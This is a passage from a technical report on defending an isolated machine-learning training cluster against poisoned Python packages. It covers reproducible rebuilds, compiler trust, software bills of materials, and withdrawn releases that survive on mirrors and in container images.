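| Time | The build tool writes the current time into the archive | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable that gives build tools a fixed time to record |
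| File order | The tool packs files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the files first |
| Paths | The compiler records the directory in which it ran | Record relative paths, or always build in the same directory |
| Randomness | The compiler invents random internal names | Give it a fixed starting value |
| Permissions | The archive copies access settings from the builder's machine | Set them to fixed values |
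| Tool versions | A newer compiler translates the same code differently | Fix the version of every build tool |

*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) summarises a list of 422 such problems that Debian's developers had documented by November 2023. Time accounted for 30% of them, randomness for 17% and paths for 16%.

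Drexel and colleagues also set up a server that rebuilds each Arch Linux package and compares the result with the official file. Sixteen packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites, did not match because of a harmless mistake. Arch's packaging script updated its version number after the build machine had fetched the dependencies, so the machine used a different version of one dependency from the one the finished script requested.

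In November 2023, 95.2% of packages in Debian's stable release for ordinary PC processors were reproducible, as were 75.8% of Arch's. Linux distributions have an advantage over PyPI because they build packages on their own machines and record the build environment. PyPI receives finished files from maintainers, who can build them however they like.

Python's packaging tools can be changed so that most packages build identically each time. *SoK* (Pohl, Novák and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on scripting languages, describes an experiment in which Benedetti and colleagues built packages repeatedly while changing conditions such as the clock and the directory. Only 12.2% of the Python packages came out the same each time. Setting a fixed time made no difference by itself, but when the researchers also changed pip to give files predictable permissions, the share rose to 98%.

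Benedetti and colleagues made both builds themselves, so they knew which source and tools they used. An intake team has only a published wheel, and must work out which commit, tools and commands the maintainers used to build it. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) call a package verifiable only if an outsider can recover all this. In their example, the maintainers of tidesurf 0.2.1 built it with version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python-like code into C. The project didn't require that exact version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and generated different C files.

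### Following 100 releases through a rebuild

In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tested how often an outsider can rebuild popular Python packages. They took 12,180 releases of 2,447 packages and removed the 1,731 releases that contained compiled parts, which left 10,449 in pure Python. They ran two automatic rebuilding tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild, on each remaining release.

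Macaron produced a wheel for 7,106 releases (68.0%) and oss-rebuild for 5,908 (56.5%). Macaron failed most often because it could not identify the source repository. Oss-rebuild often failed because it found no suitable wheel on PyPI to compare with. In 295 cases the wheel was there, but the capitalization or dashes in a folder name inside it differed from what was expected. Better tools could therefore raise these rates without maintainers changing anything.

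The researchers next compared the Python files in the repository with those in the published wheel to check whether the tools had used the right source. They could confirm this for 5,960 of macaron's rebuilds (83.9%) and 5,541 of oss-rebuild's (93.8%).

An attestation can point a rebuilding tool to the wrong commit. The attestation for freezegun 1.5.2 named the commit that had started the release workflow, but the workflow then made another commit to update the version number. Macaron used the commit named in the attestation and so built version 1.5.1.

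Only 1,092 of macaron's 7,106 new wheels (15.4%) and 1,131 of oss-rebuild's 5,908 (19.1%) were identical to the published ones. Investigating every mismatch would mean checking more than four in five wheels, so Dietrich and White wrote daleq4py, a program that removes differences that should not affect behaviour and compares what is left. It ignores comments and code formatting, the name and version of a recognised build tool, and the wheel's own list of file hashes, which changes whenever any file does. It still compares each file's contents, so an added `.pth` file would count as a difference.

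With this program, 60.2% of macaron's wheels and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's matched the published ones, counting only rebuilds whose source the researchers had confirmed. The next table starts from 100 typical releases in the whole sample, including those with compiled parts.

| Stage | macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Popular releases | 100 | 100 |
| Have no compiled parts | 86 | 86 |
| The tool produced a wheel | 58 | 49 |
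| The source matched as well | 49 | 45 |
| The wheel matched, apart from harmless differences | 29 | 36 |
| The wheel was identical (among all that the tool produced) | 9 | 9 |

Even the better tool would leave 64 of 100 popular releases unconfirmed. At that rate, a team that admits 200 updates a month could confirm about 72 of them.

Solarin and colleagues reached a similar result with their own tool. They sampled 9,000 PyPI packages, half of which had attestations. Among the packages without attestations, the tool completed a rebuild for 49.1%, and 64.6% of those rebuilds matched, so about 32% of these packages were rebuilt with a matching result. Among packages with attestations, the share was about 75%. Using the information in the attestations improved the result by only 3.6 percentage points, so it explains little of this gap. Projects that publish attestations mostly seem to have tidier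 builds as well.

Every rule for ignoring differences gives an attacker a possible hiding place. Dietrich and White reviewed their rules by hand but did not produce a machine-checked proof that they are safe. Solarin and colleagues also tolerate differences in generated `_version.py` files, which are Python code that many packages import. A checker that ignores such a file completely will miss any payload inside it.

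### PyTorch and other compiled packages

Neither tool that Dietrich and White tested builds releases with compiled parts, so the tools' rates don't cover PyTorch and the other packages whose wheels are hardest to inspect.

Benedetti and colleagues found that compiled parts did not make a package less reproducible, while Solarin and colleagues found that wheels containing them matched far less often than pure-Python wheels did. The results probably differ because a compiler gives the same output when someone runs it twice with the same settings, but an outsider seldom knows which compiler and settings the maintainers used.

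PyTorch can be reproducible in some forms. In 2021, two build servers for the Linux distribution Guix produced builds of PyTorch 1.9.0 that differed in `libtorch_cpu.so`, a large compiled library, according to an email from Guix developer Ludovic Courtès. By March 2025, Debian's package of PyTorch 2.6.0 had passed the Reproducible Builds project's tests. But Debian compiles that package itself, and the tests did not compare it with the wheels that PyTorch publishes.

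Most training clusters use PyTorch wheels that contain code for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips. No public test appears to show that anyone can reproduce these wheels exactly. NVIDIA's compiler may be one obstacle. In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of CUDA 12.6 found that compiling the same file twice gave different results, because the compiler put a changing number into an internal name. There may now be a remedy, because NVIDIA's compiler manual lists an option called `--frandom-seed`, and another compiler, GCC, has an option of the same name for such problems.

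A team can still build PyTorch for its own use without matching the published wheel. Flox, a company that sells tools for this, points out that the standard wheels support almost a dozen generations of NVIDIA hardware, and that a build for one cluster can leave out the generations it doesn't use. That makes the package smaller and leaves less code where an attacker could hide something malicious. But CUDA builds also use libraries, such as cuDNN, that NVIDIA supplies only in compiled form, so outsiders cannot rebuild them.

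### Applying the method to Ultralytics and LiteLLM

Rebuilding works well against code that an attacker adds during a build. The miner in Ultralytics 8.3.41 came from a poisoned cache, so a rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a wheel without it. A rebuild would also have exposed 8.3.45, which matched no commit in the repository.

The LiteLLM releases of March 2026 also lacked matching source. A rebuild from the nearest genuine commit would not have contained `litellm_init.pth`, the file that ran the payload at startup. But a rebuilding tool might have failed before making the comparison, and legitimate releases often fail to rebuild too. Dietrich and White mention two later LiteLLM releases that failed. Oss-rebuild did not support the build tool that 1.83.13 used, and macaron could not supply the exact build tool that 1.84.0rc1 required.

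A team that ignores failed rebuilds would therefore have let the poisoned releases in. As with attestations, it makes sense to set the rule for each package separately. For example, once batchfeed has rebuilt successfully, any later release whose rebuild fails or differs has to wait until someone has found out why.

For LiteLLM 1.107.0, the result of a rebuild would have depended on where it got its source. A team that reran the altered release workflow would have fetched the attacker's lookalike code and could have reproduced the payload. Solarin and colleagues avoid this by taking the source from the project's registered repository and building it with standard commands. Building LiteLLM's real code this way would have produced a wheel without the `cook` folder that held the payload.

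Intake teams do not have to rebuild every package themselves, because Google runs a public service, oss-rebuild, that does some of this work. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) describes it. When the service reproduces a package, apart from harmless differences, it publishes a signed record with the build instructions. A staging machine can look up these records before each transfer. The service does not cover every package, so a missing record is only weak evidence of tampering. Solarin and colleagues tried oss-rebuild on 100 popular PyPI packages outside its coverage, and it matched 25. Their own tool matched 23, and neither tool matched 71 of the packages.

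### Comparing release archives with repositories

Rebuilding xz 5.6.0 from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, because the altered build script was in the archive. Lins and colleagues point out that a reproducible build does not help if it starts from a compromised archive. The build has to start from the repository, or someone has to compare the archive with the repository.

A direct comparison would have revealed the altered `build-to-host.m4`, but it would also have flagged the harmless generated files that C projects include so that users don't have to install extra tools. Python has the same problem. Pohl and colleagues cite a study of 93,252 published files from 2,438 PyPI packages, of which 65% differed from the linked repository.

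Few distributions avoid these archives. Of about 61 Debian packages, Lins and colleagues found 10 that came straight from the repository and nine whose origin they could not establish. They want projects to create archives in a public build pipeline and to store the commands that generate test files instead of the finished files. That would have made the xz attacker's "damaged" archives harder to explain.

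In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025), the NixOS developer Julien Malka proposes ignoring the differences between the sources and comparing what they produce. NixOS, a Linux distribution, had shipped the poisoned xz, although the backdoor was inactive there. Its developers usually build from repositories, but they built xz from its release archive because of a circular dependency. Building xz from its repository requires a tool called autoconf, and NixOS needs xz to build autoconf. The release archive avoids this problem because it already contains the files that autoconf would generate.

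Malka's method works in three steps:

1. Build xz from the release archive, as before.
2. Use that xz to build the other tools, including autoconf, and then build xz again from the repository.
3. Compare the two copies of liblzma, the library that contained the backdoor. Generated files that have no effect on the result do not matter, so any difference is suspicious.

Malka tried this on a clean version of xz and got two identical files, as expected. The poisoned version did too, because a NixOS build does not look like the Debian or RPM package build that the attacker's script required. After Malka set a variable that RPM builds use, the copies differed. The one from the archive was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the other, and contained an extra function from the backdoor, `_get_cpuid`.

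The comparison worked only after someone who knew about the attack had recreated its trigger. Debian or Fedora could probably have detected the backdoor without knowing about the attack, because their normal package builds met the trigger condition. An intake team that rebuilds C libraries should therefore use the same packaging process as its cluster's distribution.

The method also works only if builds are reproducible. Malka rebuilt the basic tools of 17 NixOS versions from 2017 to 2023, and xz was reproducible in all of them. In 12 of the versions, one or two other tools were not reproducible, usually the same ones.

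*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes a way to block the xz attack without detecting it. Compiling a library should require its source code but not its test data. If the build runs in a sandbox that blocks access to the test files, the build script cannot reach the backdoor hidden in them. A simpler version is to delete the test folder before compiling and run the tests separately afterwards.

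### When the compiler itself is compromised

A rebuild can reproduce a payload even from clean source if all the builders use the same tampered compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this problem famous in a 1984 lecture, although the Air Force reviewers of Multics had raised it ten years earlier. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it inserts a backdoor. When it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both additions.

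The attacker can then delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads that source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the tampered compiler produces another tampered one. Independent builders who downloaded this compiler will get matching files that all contain the backdoor.

Diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler developed, can expose such a compiler. It requires the compiler's source code and a second compiler from elsewhere. Call the suspect compiler C, its source S and the second compiler T:

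1. Compile S with T. The result, X₁, is a working compiler. Its machine code differs from C's because T translates code in its own way, but it should behave as S specifies.
2. Compile S with X₁ to get X₂.
3. Compare X₂ with C.

If C contains no hidden additions, C and X₂ were both made by compiling S with a compiler that behaves as S specifies, so they should be identical. If C does contain hidden additions, X₂ will lack them and the files will differ. The method assumes that C's makers compiled it from S with C itself, that the compilation is reproducible, and that T does not contain the same additions.

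Another approach, called bootstrappable builds, removes the need to trust an existing compiler by starting from a program small enough for a person to check. That program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds the next, until the chain reaches a modern C compiler. Malka mentions that the Guix developers have reduced the starting program to 357 bytes. Building a compiler this way takes far more work than downloading one.

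Neither method covers the whole toolchain of a typical training cluster. NVIDIA does not publish the full source code of its CUDA compiler, so nobody outside the company can apply diverse double-compiling to it or include it in a bootstrap chain. Compilers that translate trained models, such as TVM, often have public source code. Building them from source guards against a tampered download, but not against a change like ImpNet's in the source itself.

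Malka considers a Thompson-style attack extremely hard to carry out against xz, because the tampered program would have to recognise and alter a later rebuild. Simpler attacks on build tools, such as XcodeGhost, do happen. Most teams would make better use of their time by pinning a compiler version from a distribution with reproducible builds than by bootstrapping their own compiler.

### What an isolated site gains by building for itself

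If the team installs only wheels it has built, it no longer depends on the security of each project's build pipeline and PyPI account, even if its wheels do not match the published ones. Macaron could produce a wheel for 68% of the pure-Python releases, and a person who reads a project's instructions can probably build many of the rest. Comparing the wheels is still useful because an unexplained difference may reveal an attack that the team should report.

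Rebuilding pure-Python packages takes little computing time. Dietrich and White's experiment took about 24 days on one Apple computer, or less than two minutes per attempt. At that rate, rebuilding 200 updates with one tool would take about five and a half hours. Staff time to repair failed builds will cost more than the computing, and large compiled packages such as PyTorch take much longer to build.

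A reasonable procedure for batchfeed would be:

1. Take the source from the project's repository and record the full commit hash, not just the version tag.
2. Bring in the build tools through the same intake, with their versions and hashes in a lock file.
3. Build the wheel on a disposable machine without an internet connection.
4. Repeat the build on a second machine and compare the two wheels.
5. Compare them with the wheel on PyPI, and look first at files that appear only in the published one.

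Some builds download extra files while they run. These builds fail on a machine without a connection, which shows the team inputs that nobody had listed. The fourth step is realistic because a team that controls both builds can keep everything the same. Solarin and colleagues built each package twice in their own environment, and 93% to 100% of the pairs were identical across the four package indexes they studied. A mismatch could mean someone has tampered with one of the team's own machines.

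The team must still trust the source code, the build tools and compilers, the operating system and whatever NVIDIA supplies in compiled form. Rebuilding also adds a risk, because the build machine runs code from every package and produces every wheel on the cluster. An attacker who controls that machine can poison all the packages at once. The two machines in the fourth step should therefore have different administrators, and neither machine should be able to publish to the cluster's internal index on its own.

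## Listing what is installed: software bills of materials

A poisoned release can pass all the checks described so far and run on the cluster for months before anyone discovers it. Once a warning arrives, the staff need to know which machines, if any, have that release. They can look this up if they keep a software bill of materials, or SBOM, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software.

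### What an entry contains

Two SBOM formats dominate: CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, print part of a real CycloneDX list. An entry for batchfeed in the same layout could look like this:

```
{
  "author": "Batchfeed developers",
  "name": "batchfeed",
  "version": "1.4.0",
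  "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "MIT"}}],
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/batchfeed@1.4.0",
  "bom-ref": "pkg:pypi/batchfeed@1.4.0"
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `author` | Who wrote the package, according to its own metadata |
| `name`, `version` | The package and the release |
| `licenses` | The terms on which others may use it |
| `purl` | The package URL, which combines the index, name and version, so that nobody confuses this package with an npm package of the same name |
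| `bom-ref` | A label that other parts of the list use to refer to this entry, for example to record which package depends on it |

The top of the file gives the time at which someone made the list and the tool they used.

This entry has no hash. The genuine and poisoned torchtriton files apparently had the same name and version, so a reader could not have distinguished them using entries like this one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added hashes to its recommended fields in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). pip doesn't keep a wheel's hash after installing it from an index, so the intake team should copy the hash from the lock file.

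### Lists from source files, builds and installed systems

CISA and its German counterpart, the BSI, distinguish six types of SBOM according to the stage at which someone makes the list, as Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, explain. For a training cluster, three sources matter most:

| Source of the list | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source files, such as a project's requirements | The packages that the developers asked for | Exact versions and transitive dependencies, if there is no lock file, and system libraries |
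| A build, such as that of a wheel or container image | What went into that file, and sometimes the build tools | Anything that someone installs later |
| An installed system | The packages and versions now on one machine, including those of the operating system | Libraries hidden inside packages, and releases that someone has since replaced |

A list made from an installed system covers only that machine, so staff need one for each machine or shared environment, and a new one after every change. They should also keep the old lists. If a researcher installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 in the morning and upgraded in the afternoon, a list made that evening would show only the clean release, even though the payload had already run.

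### What a search can answer

Suppose the staff keep one list per machine in a folder called `sboms`. After the LiteLLM warning of March 2026, they could have searched all the lists with one command:

```
grep -lF "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8" sboms/*.json
```

This prints the name of every file that mentions the release, and so the name of every affected machine. It takes seconds. Asking the researchers would be slower and less reliable, because many people had LiteLLM only as a dependency of other software.

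An SBOM cannot show that a release is poisoned. Before the warning, the entry for LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have looked like any other, with the correct name, version and licence, because the attackers published it as LiteLLM. The list helps only after someone has found the payload by other means.

A software bill of materials also does not show what a payload has done. The `.pth` file that the mailreader malware left behind did not belong to any package, so a list of packages would omit it. A payload could also alter the installation records that a tool uses to make the list. The intake team's list of admitted releases is harder to falsify if the team keeps it on a separate machine. The internal index's download log can show which machine fetched each file, but it does not record copies that researchers pass to each other.

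### How accurate the lists are

Researchers have mostly tested SBOM tools on source repositories, and the results for Python are poor. Wang and colleagues ran six tools on 3,287 repositories in October 2024 and newer versions of the same tools a year later. On Python projects, pairs of tools agreed on an average of about 10% of their entries in the first round and 8% in the second.

This measure is strict, since two entries matched only if they had the same name and a similar version and package URL. For one pair of tools, agreement on Python projects rose from 11% to 55% when only the names had to match. But someone looking for a poisoned release needs to know the version too.

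Wang and colleagues also checked the lists for 100 Python repositories against 660 dependencies they had verified by hand. GitHub's gh-sbom found the largest share, 58.5%, but it produced a usable list for only 36 of the repositories. Syft, a popular tool from Anchore, found 12.4%, and one of the six tools found none.

Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, used a different reference. They took 200 Python repositories, installed each project's dependencies with pip, and recorded what pip had installed. They then compared this with lists that four tools had made from the repositories:

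| Tool | Share of installed packages that it listed | Share of its entries that pip had installed | Correct version, among packages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub SBOM Tool | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 20.3% | 27.4% |

Multiplying the first and last columns suggests that a search for an exact release would succeed about 46% of the time with Microsoft's tool and 12% with GitHub's. This estimate is rough because both columns are averages over repositories. Some of the surplus entries are real components that pip does not install, such as the GitHub Actions components in a project's build pipeline.

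Microsoft's tool did much worse in the other study, finding only 24% of the dependencies, probably because the two studies defined the right answer differently. Wang and colleagues counted what a project declares or imports, while Bhuiyan and colleagues counted what pip installs. According to Reichmann and colleagues, Microsoft's tool runs pip to work out a project's dependencies, so it had an advantage in the study by Bhuiyan and colleagues.

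Many versions are missing because developers never stated them. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 Python entries without a version in GitHub's lists, and in 62% of them the project's requirements file gave no version. When the version is missing, GitHub's tool also leaves out everything the package depends on. Searches for known flaws become less precise too. Version 77.0.3 of setuptools had two known flaws, but a search without a version returned six.

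### What a complete dependency list changes

The tools are much more accurate when they have a lock file to read. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2026) shows this with gym, a reinforcement-learning library from OpenAI. Its requirements file names 15 dependencies, but Syft and Trivy each found only the five listed with an exact version. The researchers then used Poetry, another Python package manager, to work out the full set of dependencies and write a lock file. Both tools listed the same 32 dependencies from that file.

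They repeated the test on 65 Python lock files with 1,997 dependencies, and neither tool missed a dependency or listed an extra one. The results were checked against the same lock files, so the test shows that the tools read lock files correctly, not that every machine contains what its lock file lists. Lock files can also be difficult to create. The researchers' automatic method worked for only 42 of the 220 Python projects that lacked one, mainly because Python has so many build tools. An intake team that installs from lock files has already done this work.

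A lock file is not always enough in other languages. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested three tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. With lock files available, they listed these shares of the dependencies:

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

Most of the gaps had identifiable causes. Syft and Trivy left out many JavaScript packages that only developers use, such as testing tools. cdxgen skipped any folder named `examples`. Prado and colleagues argue that better programming alone cannot fix these differences, because the standards specify how to describe a dependency but not which dependencies to include. A list for customers may not need development tools, but on a cluster those tools run with the same permissions as everything else.

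Without a lock file, Syft and Trivy produced a valid but empty SBOM for these projects. A search of an empty SBOM finds nothing, which looks the same as a clean result. The staff should check that each SBOM has a plausible number of entries and includes a package they know is present.

Some tools fill gaps in their lists by installing packages or running a project's `setup.py`. Reichmann and colleagues warn that this can run a payload, so it should be done on a disposable machine. Tools that look up missing details on the internet will produce less complete lists behind an air gap. On the cluster, reading the metadata that pip leaves beside each installed package is safer, because it gives the exact name and version without running the package. The SBOM tool must go through intake like any other scanner.

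### Libraries hidden inside wheels

Even a perfect list of Python packages leaves out much of the code on a training cluster. The wheels of numerical and machine-learning packages often include copies of compiled libraries from other projects, so users don't have to install them separately. NumPy's wheels, for example, contain the linear-algebra library OpenBLAS. Python's ordinary package metadata has no field for the name or version of such a library.

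Larson (2025), a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, calls these "phantom dependencies", a term the company Endor Labs coined in 2023. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025) gives the example of Pillow, an image-processing package whose wheel contains 16 compiled libraries. Syft and its companion scanner Grype detected none of them.

PEP 770, which Python's developers accepted in April 2025, lets a wheel carry its own SBOM files in a folder called `.dist-info/sboms`. In outline, it works like this:

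1. While building the wheel, a tool copies in the compiled libraries it needs and writes their names and versions to an SBOM file.
2. The tool places that file in the wheel's `sboms` folder.
3. When someone installs the wheel, the installer copies the folder to the machine along with the package.
4. An SBOM tool that scans the machine reads the file and adds the libraries to its own list.

Build tools can automatically add a library to the software bill of materials if it comes from a source such as a Linux distribution. If a project compiles a library itself, someone may have to write the entry by hand.

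Later in 2025, more than 300 projects on PyPI were publishing such files, according to Larson's *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*. That was a small share of PyPI's more than 600,000 projects, although most of those probably have no compiled libraries to list. The number should grow as projects publish new releases, because the common wheel-building tools auditwheel and cibuildwheel had adopted the standard. Until a package adopts PEP 770, the staff can look for compiled files in its wheel and record them by hand. They should treat the project's own list as unverified, because an attacker who controls the build can leave a library out.

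The tools also miss code that enters a program in other ways. Reichmann and colleagues tested five tools on small programs in six languages. None detected a source file copied from another project or recorded that a program used the system's C library. Official definitions differ on whether system libraries count as components.

### A search for the xz backdoor

Freund told the public about the xz backdoor on 29 March 2024. Two hypothetical laboratories searched their lists of installed software that day. Each had a login server running Debian's testing branch and training machines running Debian's stable release.

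The first laboratory had made its list from the source files of its Python projects. Searching that list for xz or liblzma would have found nothing, because it named packages such as PyTorch, while the affected library came with the operating system. Python's `lzma` module would not have appeared either, because it is part of Python itself. The staff might have concluded that they were safe while the backdoor was present on their login server.

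The second laboratory had scanned its installed systems, so its lists included Debian's packages:

| Machine | Entry | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Login server, Debian testing | `liblzma5`, version 5.6.0 | Contains the backdoor |
| Training machines, Debian stable | `liblzma5`, version 5.4.1 | Older than the poisoned releases |

This laboratory could have identified the affected server within minutes if the staff knew what to search for. Debian calls the library package `liblzma5`, while Fedora calls it `xz-libs`. After the repair, a search for any version beginning with 5.6.1 would also have flagged machines that were already safe, because Debian numbered its clean replacement `5.6.1+really5.4.5-1`.

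The second laboratory could still have missed copies of liblzma inside Python wheels. Pillow bundles the library, and at the time no standard metadata recorded its version. A poisoned copy there would probably have been harmless, because the attacker's script targeted only Debian and RPM package builds. But nobody could be sure of that on the first day, so the staff would have had to open the wheels and check.

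### Models and datasets

An AI bill of materials extends the list to trained models and datasets. CycloneDX and SPDX both have fields for them, including a model's origin, the data used to train it and the licences that apply. In May 2026 CISA and its partners in the G7 countries and the European Union published separate guidance on the minimum contents of such lists.

The extra entries let a developer trace a problem through several generations of models. If someone reports that a public dataset is poisoned, the developer can find every model trained on it and every later model fine-tuned from one of those.

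A record of which lock file each training run used is also useful. If batchfeed 1.4.0 turns out to have contained tampered loss code, removing it from the cluster does not repair the models trained with it, but researchers can use the record to find which models to test or retrain. Like an ordinary SBOM, the record does not show whether a model contains a backdoor.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 called for rules under which software suppliers would give federal buyers an SBOM. CMS's *New cybersecurity guidance from CISA for Software Bill Of Materials (SBOM)* (2025), an article from the agency that runs Medicare, lists the next steps as a first set of minimum elements for SBOMs in 2021 and a directive on secure software development in 2022. The directive let each agency decide when to ask for an SBOM. In January 2026 the White House budget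 office withdrew the directive and told agencies to set their own requirements according to risk. Agencies may still demand an SBOM, but no general rule requires every federal supplier to provide one.

Individual programmes can be stricter. Contractors for the Golden Dome missile-defence system will have to document components throughout their supply chains, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

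In July 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 list of minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) with a new one, co-written with 17 partner agencies in the United States and abroad. The new list adds ten fields, including the hash, the licence and the stage at which the SBOM was made. It sets out what buyers should ask for but creates no new legal requirements. The SBOM company Cybeats points out that it also sets no minimum depth for listing dependencies.

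From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in the technical documentation of products with digital elements, which covers most software sold in the EU. Manufacturers do not have to publish the SBOM. It needs to list only the top-level dependencies, so a product could comply and still omit a transitive dependency such as LiteLLM.

Neither set of rules generally requires a laboratory to list the packages on its own cluster. The rules affect a laboratory mainly through the commercial software it buys. Volunteers who publish free packages on PyPI without commercial aims fall outside the European law.

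### Whether SBOMs should be compulsory

Supporters of software bills of materials (SBOMs) argue that organisations use too much software to track by hand. They often cite Log4Shell, a severe flaw found in 2021 in a widely used Java library. A fix was available within weeks, but organisations struggled to find every product that contained the library, and a US government review board thought the flaw might persist for a decade or longer. Requiring suppliers to provide SBOMs matters most for closed products, because customers cannot inspect these themselves and depend on the supplier for the list. CISA accepts that SBOMs will not solve every supply-chain problem but considers them a necessary step.

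Many critics doubt the required lists will be good enough. None of the 10,000 GitHub lists that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined met the 2021 minimum, because all lacked suppliers' names. Prado and colleagues warn that a company's choice of tool alone could cause it to break the European rules without noticing. Wang and colleagues object that a file can contain every field a format requires and still describe the software badly. Larson expects the rules to increase demands on open-source maintainers and hopes that PEP 770 will let users produce the lists themselves.

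Another complaint is that accurate lists produce too many warnings. Zhou and colleagues ran two scanners that look for known flaws on accurate SBOMs from 16 projects. They checked the 113 reported flaws by hand and confirmed nine. The other 92% were false alarms, mostly because the project never used the faulty part of the package. Discarding warnings about unused functions left 42.

That filter is sensible for ordinary flaws but dangerous for poisoned releases. The payload in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran even if no program used LiteLLM, so the staff should act on every match with a known malicious release, even if no one appears to use the package.

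The critics' evidence is stronger against careless lists than against SBOMs themselves. The failures in Python come largely from missing versions and dependencies, and a lock file records both with little effort. A legal requirement that can be met by listing only top-level dependencies does not ensure that detail. Compulsory SBOMs will help an isolated laboratory most with compiled commercial software, such as NVIDIA's libraries, which the laboratory can neither read nor rebuild. It should ask those suppliers for a list of transitive dependencies and hashes as a condition of purchase, and make its own lists for everything else.

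## Limiting and repairing the damage of a bad intake

A list of installed software is useful only once staff know which release to search for. Automatic alerts can warn staff on a connected network about a poisoned release within hours. Someone has to carry that warning into an isolated network, and until then users can still install the release from the internal index.

### Withdrawn releases that survive in copies

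In August 2025, PyPI (2025) began publishing which projects it has quarantined, in a form that installers and mirrors can read automatically. Maintainers can also take the milder step of "yanking" a faulty release. Installers skip a yanked release unless the user requests that exact version, so they can still install it from a lock file.

Neither measure affects files that someone has already copied. A staging machine that collected the poisoned LiteLLM releases in March 2026, before the quarantine, would have kept them.

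Public mirrors, which are copies of PyPI on other servers, have the same problem even though they are always online. Bandersnatch, the mirroring program, adds new packages but does not automatically delete those that PyPI has removed. In the GitHub discussion *Packages are not automatically deleted + delete CLI bugs*, a Bandersnatch user reports that torchtriton stayed on a mirror after PyPI had deleted it. Another user describes a malicious package that a mirror copied on 6 March. Bandersnatch detected a day later that PyPI had removed it, but the copy stayed until an operator deleted it by hand on 18 March.

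Two papers, *IntelliRadar* (2024) and *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), count malicious packages on large mirrors. Both counts date from the first half of 2024.

| Mirror | *IntelliRadar* | *Cutting the Gordian Knot* |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | 781 | 1,039 |
| Tencent | 168 | 1,225 |
| Douban | 53 | 1,219 |
| BFSU | 9 | 1,034 |
| Aliyun | 1 | 1 |
| Huawei | No figure | 2 |

The counts probably differ so much because the researchers worked from different lists of malicious packages. The second paper also counts a package once for each mirror that holds it, which brings its total to more than 4,500. Tsinghua and BFSU had almost the same number, as did Tencent and Douban, so there were probably between 1,200 and 2,300 different packages. Users had downloaded these leftover packages more than 200,000 times. Aliyun and Huawei had almost none, which suggests that a mirror's operators can keep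 up with removals.

Google's public server for Go packages keeps old versions so that developers can always rebuild old programs. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) traced a campaign of 2,289 malicious package versions. Of those that were gone from GitHub, at least 99.4% were still available from Google's server. An isolated site also keeps old releases so that it can repeat earlier work, and it runs the same risk of keeping malicious ones available after they have been removed at the source.

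Container images preserve poisoned software too. *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, describes a search of about 15 terabytes of images from Docker Hub, the main public site for them. More than a year after Freund exposed the xz backdoor, 12 Debian images there still contained it. Binarly then found images that other people had built on these, bringing the total to more than 35. Four of the images built on them were still the newest of their kind in their repositories.

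The true number is probably higher, because Binarly checked only Debian-based images and a small part of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories. Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images, but they left them in place. The danger is limited because only the holder of the backdoor's private key can use it, and only by connecting to a container that runs the login service. Even so, a laboratory that took in one of these images in 2025 would have let in a backdoor that was already widely known.

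A staging machine that works from an old uv lock file could also fetch a withdrawn release from PyPI's own file server. The lock file contains the direct address of each file, and PyPI removes a deleted package from its index without erasing the files. For CERT.at's *Lock the Ghost* (2026), an analyst published a harmless package on PyPI's test site, recorded it in a uv lock file and then deleted the package. An ordinary installation then failed, but `uv sync` succeeded.

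The same thing could happen inside the isolated network. If a researcher's uv lock file contains the internal server address of a file from a deleted release, uv can probably still install that file, although a Bandersnatch developer argued that such leftover files only waste disk space because the index page no longer lists them. Staff therefore have to delete the file itself as well as its entry in the index.

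### Carrying warnings inward

OSV, a public database of software flaws, also lists malicious packages. Their record numbers begin with "MAL-", and the LiteLLM attack of March 2026 is MAL-2026-2144 (Douglas, 2026, *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*). PyPI's report on LiteLLM gives the same attack a second number, PYSEC-2026-2, so staff should search by package and version instead of record number.

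OSV-Scanner, a free program from Google, compares an SBOM with this database. Google's *Offline Mode* explains how to do it without a connection. The records for PyPI are available as a single file, `all.zip`, which the team can carry across and store in a folder such as `/srv/advisories/osv-scanner/PyPI`. These commands then check one machine's list:

```
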